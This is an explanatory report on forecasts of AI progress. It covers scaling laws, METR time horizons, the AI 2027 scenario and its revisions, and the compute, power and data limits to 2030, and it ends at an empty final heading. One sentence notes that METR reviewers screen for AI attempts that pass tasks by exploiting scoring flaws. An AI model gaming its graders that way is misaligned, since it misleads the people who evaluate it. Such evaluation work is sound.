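# Forecasts of generative AI progress over the short, medium and long term, and the case for stagnation

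## What AI forecasts predict and how far ahead they look

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images, sound or video on request. Its best-known products are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of them run on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers tune on huge amounts of text until it is good at predicting what comes next. Companies also sell agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor so that they can carry out a task over many steps.

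Forecasts of AI progress estimate how fast AI systems will improve and when they will be able to do particular kinds of work. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research in 2027, some expect change over several decades, and some expect improvement to stall. These forecasts differ partly because people forecast different things, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

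### What drives progress

Improvement in generative AI depends on five inputs: compute, data, algorithms, researchers and money. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model (training compute) or to run it (inference compute). Data is the text, code and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods of training, and researchers are the people who find better ones. Money pays for the other inputs, above all chips, buildings and electricity. Sarma and colleagues report that training compute for the most capable models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Better algorithms get the same result from less calculation, so forecasters often use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted so that doubling efficiency counts the same as doubling compute.

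In one respect researchers can put a number on what more compute buys. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model works through text and at each point gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its prediction error, or loss, is low when the true continuation had a high probability. A scaling law is an observed regularity by which this error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. For compute it looks like this:

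error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents of about this size in 2020. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error would take about a million times the compute. Steady gains therefore require compute to keep multiplying. At the historical growth of four- to sixfold a year, the formula gives a fall in error of 7 to 9% a year. If compute only doubled each year, the error would fall by 3.4% a year.

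The formula does not show how much a lower error matters to anyone using the model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. (Kaplan is now chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.) But Sarma and colleagues regard the link between loss and general intelligence as unclear.

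The error also doesn't always fall at a steady rate. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the loss of 13 of its models since 2022, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The steep stretch covers less than a year at one company, so it is weak evidence for a long extrapolation. The fitted line also doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from more compute, better algorithms, or training data that resembles the test code more closely.

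This scaling law does not cover two later sources of gains, reinforcement learning and longer inference. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Longer inference uses more computation per question, as in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), which developers trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so a model can become much more useful while that loss stays the same.

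Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. The research group Epoch AI examined several measures of AI capability and found a recent speed-up in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The group warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Choosing a new research direction is one such task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Forecasters who expect broad progress from recent gains in programming assume that those gains will carry over to tasks that are harder to verify.

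### How researchers measure a task time horizon

Many forecasts start from one measure, the task time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
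2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful attempts (an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples) becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
3. The AI model, connected to suitable tools, makes six independent attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
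4. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, a logistic curve, to the results. It gives the chance of success for each length of task.

One way to write the curve is P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time for a task, h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with h of two hours and b of 1 would succeed on 80% of attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its 50% task time horizon would be two hours and its 80% task time horizon would be 30 minutes.

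The models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours, according to METR's 2025 post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In the paper of the same name, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, could complete tasks that took people around 50 minutes half the time. By February 2026, METR's estimate of this task length for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

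The measure describes the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as how long an AI system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a task time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

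Estimates for individual models are also rough. METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. According to a March note on modelling choices by METR (2026), the selection of tasks can shift a result by a factor of two in either direction, and fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% values by up to 35% and raises 80% values by up to 100%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move a model's value by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, meaning how long the task time horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The analysis did not test the possibility that METR gave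 the harder tasks to stronger people, which could alter the doubling time too.

The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single point on the chart, but multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. So moving from three minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold rise. Anyone who extrapolates by counting doublings treats the two as equally difficult.

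### The three forecast horizons

A forecast horizon is how far into the future a forecast extends, and is unrelated to task length. In this report, the short term is up to about two years, the medium term is three to ten years, and the long term is more than ten.

Short-term forecasts usually concern quantities that people already measure, such as test scores, task time horizons and the revenue of AI companies. Anyone can soon check these forecasts against the results.

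Medium-term forecasts usually cover the automation of AI research and the first large effects on productivity and employment. Forecasters have to judge whether compute can keep growing at today's rate and whether AI will speed up its own development. Those who disagree on the second question can place the same event in different horizons, as when one expects AI research to be automated in 2027 (short term) and another expects it in 2033 (medium term).

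Most long-term forecasts estimate when machines could replace human work in general. Many use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Nobody has a track record of predicting this. Past forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast, though this finding is based on a small set of predictions.

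### Four methods of forecasting

**Trend extrapolation** projects a measured trend forward. In January 2026 the longest 50% task time horizon on record was about five hours, and it had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would bring it to 20 hours by the end of 2026, so the trend implies somewhat less than that. Cotra recounts raising the median guess to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40.

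The further ahead a forecast extrapolates, the more the choice of trend matters. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the blogger foxphilip gives a doubling time of around seven months for the whole period and around 3.5 months since reasoning models arrived. Getting from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes between seven and eight doublings, or a little over four years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one. Both estimates assume that the trend continues, and extrapolation can't predict when it will break.

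**Explicit models** replace the single line with a chain of assumptions. Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model estimated how much computation a human brain performs and projected when comparable computing resources would be available. Its median date was around 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback from AI that helps with AI research. The main advantage of such models is that readers can dispute each assumption separately. However, Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to the biological estimates move the *Biological Anchors* date by decades, and neither model has had a systematic independent test.

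**Expert judgement** is gathered through surveys, forecasting platforms or prediction markets. It can account for factors that no dataset captures, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. For example, in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Crowd forecasting platforms have a good record on well-specified questions that resolve soon, but that record is weak evidence of their skill on questions that resolve in 20 years.

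**Scenarios** are detailed possible futures that planners use to test their plans, usually with no probability attached. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published four scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which innovation advances or slows down. An unlikely scenario can still be useful, just as armies plan for wars they don't expect, but readers may mistake a vivid scenario for a prediction.

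In practice, forecasts mix these methods. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours combined extrapolation with judgement, and the parameters of an explicit model often come from experts' guesses.

### Slower progress and slow diffusion

Stagnation is a period of years in which the most capable AI systems improve little or not at all, whatever the cause. Progress could slow in four ways, any of which could lead to stagnation if it went far enough.

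- A **technical plateau** is stagnation because current methods no longer yield useful gains, even with more compute and data. Loss might stop falling, or it might go on falling while the models became no more useful.
- An **input slowdown** happens when compute, power, chips or data grow more slowly than before. The scaling law can hold perfectly throughout.
- A **funding retreat** happens when investors or lenders stop paying for larger systems. Tighter credit could bring one about while the technology was still improving.
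- A **deliberate slowdown** is a choice by companies or governments, usually for safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they are better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. A limit on pretraining loss alone would leave gains from reinforcement learning untouched.

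The routes to stagnation can reinforce one another. Disappointing models could drive investors away, and the loss of funding would then slow the growth of compute. The result might look much the same from outside whichever came first. The remedies differ, though, because new investment can end a funding retreat but does little about a technical plateau.

All four routes concern the technology itself. Diffusion is its spread into everyday use in firms and households, which can be slow even while the technology improves quickly. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing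 came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a firm around one. Even if models stopped improving tomorrow, firms could still spend years learning to use the ones they have.

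## Forecasts for the next two years: AI research automated in 2027

Forecasters who expect very rapid progress usually expect AI to take over AI research first. Nearly all of that research happens on computers, where people write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. AI systems already do much of the coding. Faster research yields better algorithms, which make AI systems more useful for research. If each round of this loop takes less time than the one before, years of progress could happen in months.

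The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has worked out this argument in the most detail. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo answers the common objection that today's models lack some essential ability by saying that researchers have spent ten years overcoming one supposed limit after another. Two gaps still look serious to him: models don't keep learning from experience as people do, and they need far more data than people do. But AI may not need either ability to speed up AI research, and faster research would help to close both gaps.

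### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells this story month by month through an invented company, OpenBrain. Its agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable, and it builds the world's largest data centres. In March 2027 it has what *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) calls a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. By the middle of that year OpenBrain's research runs at ten times its normal pace. A superhuman AI researcher named Agent-4 follows, and then superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. The story has two endings, one in which companies race on and one in which they slow down.

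Many readers took the title as the date by which the team thought all this would probably have happened. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Lifland recalls in *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the story's timing matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

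### How the AI Futures Model works

A scenario shows one path. To put probabilities on dates, the group uses an explicit model, which it rebuilt in December 2025. The model runs in a loop:

1. Effective compute grows as the leading company buys more training compute and its researchers find more efficient methods.
2. More effective compute means better coding. To find how much full automation would take, the original version extends METR's trend in task time horizons until it reaches the length that the forecaster thinks full automation requires.
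3. Better coding speeds up research, with limits. AI agents write the code for experiments faster, but the experiments still need compute to run.
4. More effective compute also improves research judgement, which the group calls research taste. This is the skill of setting a direction, choosing experiments and learning from the results, so better judgement gets more out of each experiment.
5. Faster research makes training more efficient, which raises effective compute. Each further gain is harder to find than the last.

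The group runs this loop many times with different assumptions and records when each run reaches certain milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In the model, this requires research judgement equal to that of the top human researcher.
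- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

Progress after AI takes over research depends heavily on the ratio between the time each doubling of research speed takes and the time the previous doubling took. The group estimates this ratio for improvements in judgement alone, with no extra compute. In the model behind *AI 2027* it was about 0.7, so each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case it is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 17 months at a ratio of 0.7 and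 45 months at 1.2. Only 38% of the simulations had a ratio below 1. Growth in compute shortens these times, so superintelligence can still arrive fairly quickly in simulations where the ratio is above 1.

Only some of the model's numbers come from data, and the rest are the group's guesses, so its members adjust the output using their own judgement. In December 2025 Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which the model leaves out.

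### Coding speed-up and revenue as alternatives

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to estimate when AI will automate coding, because they had come to see two large weaknesses in the task time horizon.

Nobody knows how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage. For a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, the AI Futures Project's 2025 *Timelines Forecast* gives central estimates of ten years from Lifland and 1.5 months from a colleague. The larger figure is 80 times the smaller, or a little over six doublings. That shifts the forecast arrival date by about two years if the task time horizon doubles every four months, and by nearly four years if it doubles every seven.

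Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. The group prefers a curve on which each doubling comes sooner than the last, because an AI system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Kokotajlo calculated in December 2025 that assuming a plain exponential instead would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, brought the date forward again to 2030.

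The group's preferred alternative is coding speed-up, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder, the gain from AI, grows exponentially:

speed-up − 1 = (speed-up today − 1) × 2^(months / doubling time)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain (the speed-up minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The other rows below use illustrative numbers to show how much the date changes with the estimates.

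| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Speed-up required | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's medians) | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

Raising the required speed-up from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months, so the target matters much less here than it does for the task time horizon. The weak point is the starting value. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is a judgement between these figures. Getting from speed-up to replacement also needs a separate argument, since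 a tool that made every engineer 20 times faster might still be useless without an engineer.

The third method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project links the leading developer's yearly revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group extends that relationship and guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for its customers.

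The three methods gave similar dates, which made the group a little more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fit their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple rule's results before choosing some of the numbers.

### How the dates have moved

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
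|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The move to around 2030 came mostly from corrections to the model. With Lifland's median numbers, one version of the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, because the old model had left out diminishing returns and a bug had exaggerated the benefit of partly automated coding. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, the compute needed for experiments added about another, and revised estimates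 of other quantities added the fifth.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved the dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reporting that newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the task time horizon required for the milestone, at 80% success, from three years to one. This cut was a judgement about what the milestone requires rather than the result of a measurement. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, it alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

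By August the medians had moved earlier again, but the ranges were still wide. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070. The group had also found that progress on measurable quantities was about three-quarters as fast as in *AI 2027*.

### The forecast of November 2026

The largest revision came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The same speed-up comes five months later in *AI 2027*.

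All the group's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of its arrival before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. They reached these figures after comparing several methods:

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
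| Research judgement | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Staff reports of how much faster AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point of capability | The growing effect on research of each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
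| Tom Davidson's simple model | A feedback loop in which software improves itself without extra compute | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The method based on research judgement assumes no further acceleration. It gives a date in 2027 because the recent pace is so far above the historical one. The estimate from labour speed-up also leaves out further automation, so its date could be too late, but staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the date too early. Davidson's result holds only if software can improve itself in this way, so it isn't evidence that software will do so.

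To get its earliest date, the group kept its existing model and discarded every simulated history that didn't show a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining histories, AI usually had good research judgement already. In the median one, it matched a typical human researcher by September 2026, and automation then sped up progress further. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because that implied slower growth than in most of the remaining histories.

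All these methods point to a period of about a year and a half, but they are far from independent, because the acceleration estimate, the staff reports and the automation figures all describe one company, Anthropic. If its progress was unusual in 2026, or its staff misjudged the effect of AI, several of the dates would be wrong.

### What a surprise says about the model

In August, the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues treat the surprise as evidence that progress is faster than they had thought. If the estimate is right, AI was already adding much more to research than the model predicted, and it is reasonable to expect the next steps sooner.

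The same surprise is a reason to trust the model less. For example, a reader who was 80% confident in the model, and who gave an acceleration this large a 20% chance if the model was wrong, should now be about 44% confident in it. Filtering the simulations doesn't fix this, because it keeps the model's structure and selects only the most extreme runs. The group examined several explanations for the error without reaching a firm conclusion. In December 2025 it had sharply reduced the modelled effect of AI on research before full coding automation, and its own reading of METR's estimate now suggests that the reduction was too large.

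Distrust of the model is a reason to widen the range of dates, but not necessarily to move them later, since a model that missed an acceleration may be too slow in other ways. The estimate of the acceleration is also uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2, close to what the model predicted.

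In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) endorses METR's findings but disputes this step of the forecast. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and METR did not rule out that the extra compute explains much of the acceleration. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the compute for experiments relative to trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's contribution did not change.

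Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that staff report, which reached 12-fold in informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026. Even a sevenfold speed-up of each researcher's work, which yields an overall acceleration of about 1.6-fold in Greenblatt's model, would imply that Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3-fold. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast forecast, because the OpenAI researchers were choosing between the newest AI and GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. However, this difference doesn't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 1.3 and 12.

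The forecast for TED-AI also assumes that ability in AI research soon carries over to other fields. Even if AI automates AI research in 2027, it may not match experts in law, medicine or management a few months later. Progress in those fields may depend on data that a company can't produce on its own computers, and METR's findings about AI research have no bearing on that question, as Tadepalli points out. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. A reader could therefore accept the date for the superhuman AI researcher and still expect TED-AI to arrive years later.

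In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) objects to the measurements behind the earlier forecasts. He compares the task lengths in *AI 2027* with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the scenario's figures are more than 100 times too long at 80% success. This is a strong objection to forecasts that extrapolate the task time horizon, but a weaker one to the November update, which mostly uses other evidence. However, Naam's figures also fit poorly with the idea that AI already has the judgement of a typical researcher.

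### The condition of no deliberate slowdown

The 2027 dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by companies or governments. The group has used this condition since August. Before that, its members had not agreed on whether to allow for government intervention, so part of the difference between older and newer forecasts may come from this change. The condition doesn't rule out slower growth in compute and staff, which the model already includes.

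The condition that no slowdown occurs can change the forecast considerably. If someone gave a 60% chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance to a slowdown that would delay it past that year, the overall chance would be 45%. The group hopes for such a delay. It argues that companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

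### Other forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Some people who share the group's general outlook expect slightly later dates. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, none existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz considers the shift to earlier dates correct but worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

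Anthropic predicted AGI-level systems by early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged about 6% likely to come true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast.

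That date is close to the AI Futures Project's, but OpenAI's milestone is less demanding. OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision, while a superhuman AI researcher would leave human researchers with nothing useful to add. At OpenAI in September 2026, people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI could meet its target on time and still need people for that work.

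## Forecasts to 2030: progress continues until power, chips or data run short

The forecasts for 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research. Other forecasters estimate how long the inputs to AI development can keep multiplying. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, finds no single obstacle that would clearly end current trends before 2030. Benjamin Todd largely agrees in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, but he expects chips, power and researchers to run short soon after 2030. He defines AGI as AI that is better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks, and concludes that either it will arrive by around 2030 or progress will slow markedly.

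### Growth rates that cannot last

The first three rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The rate for power comes from Epoch AI's 2025 report.

| Input | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest language models | 5 times | 3,100 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 530 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 98 times |
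| Power drawn by the largest training runs | 2.1 times | 41 times |

Cost grows more slowly than compute because a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more compute each year. Power use grows even more slowly because chips are becoming more energy-efficient and longer training runs spread the work over more days.

Suppose a training run cost $300 million in 2025. If costs grew 3.5 times a year, its successor in 2030 would cost about $160 billion, which a few companies might just be able to afford. The one in 2035 would cost about $80 trillion, most of the world's yearly output. Even at the lower rate of 2.5 times a year that Epoch AI gave in 2025, the 2035 run would cost about $3 trillion. Power is also a constraint. The 2025 report expects the largest runs to need about 10 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. Five more years of the same growth would raise that to about 410 gigawatts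 for a single run. All US power plants together produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*.

Training runs are also growing faster than the world's supply of chips. A leading run in 2025 used about 2.5% of all installed AI computing capacity. If runs stayed the same length and both trends continued, that share would roughly double every year and reach 40% after four years.

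### The limits on a single training run

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would probably be feasible by then. GPT-4 was about that much larger than GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic for more than a few paragraphs. The estimate treats each limit separately:

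| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030, compared with GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over several sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Communication delays | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Power looked likely to run short first. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts. A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be 5,000 times the size of Llama's. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had about 5 gigawatts for nearly 300 data centres. The best-resourced company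 might get about 8 gigawatts by splitting the run between regions.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money to expanding the power supply. Building it would add perhaps 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030, but new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants in the United States have recently waited around five years for a grid connection.

The same run would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. If one company can get at most a fifth of the supply, the world would need about 100 million. In 2024 the tightest stages of production were memory and packaging, which joins the memory to processors. Making the processors was not a major constraint, because that year's H100s needed only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. By October 2026 AI chips took about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, according to 80,000 Hours.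 AI can't keep taking capacity from mobile phones for much longer, so further growth will depend on new factories.

Communication delays limit training because some steps must happen in sequence. A model processes its data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. Thousands of chips can share the work on a batch, but the next batch can't start until the adjustment is done, and within a batch the model's layers must run one after another. Larger models have more layers and need more batches. Developers can make the batches larger, but beyond a certain size the extra data adds little. Epoch AI estimates that this limit is well beyond what power or chips would allow by 2030.

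Distance between sites limits training less than one might expect. A signal takes about 110 milliseconds to travel twice around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop, which allows 240 million adjustments to the model in a 300-day training run.

Training runs can't keep getting longer forever either. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A rival who started later could use better chips and methods and finish with a better model.

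### When human-written text runs out

The 2024 estimate put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), about 30 times the largest known training set. Training is most efficient when the model grows in proportion to the data, so 30 times the data calls for a model 30 times as large and 900 times the compute. That would allow a training run with about 4,000 times GPT-4's compute, less than the 10,000 times that the other limits permit. Training sets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI judged in 2025 that companies could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027.

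Developers could ease a shortage of text by training on images, video and sound. The internet holds around ten trillion seconds of video and perhaps as many images, which might add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens. This data may not fully replace text, because nobody has shown that video helps much with tasks such as writing code.

Synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training, is a more promising solution. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a model can write thousands of programs, a computer can test them, and the next model can learn from those that pass. Epoch AI estimated that generating a whole training set this way might take as much compute as the training itself. Doubling the compute needed would delay a company whose compute grows fivefold a year by about five months.

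Reinforcement learning produces the most training data from a given amount of human data. To train its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek used problems totalling tens of millions of tokens, and the model generated trillions of tokens of attempted solutions to them. Todd thinks this method largely solves the data shortage.

There are two main doubts about synthetic data. Models trained mostly on AI output may get worse, especially when checks miss errors. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, points to signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of this second doubt. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, whose solutions were not in any training text. But mathematics is unusually easy to check. In business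 strategy or management, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was good, the shortage of useful training data could last much longer.

### What the 2026 data show

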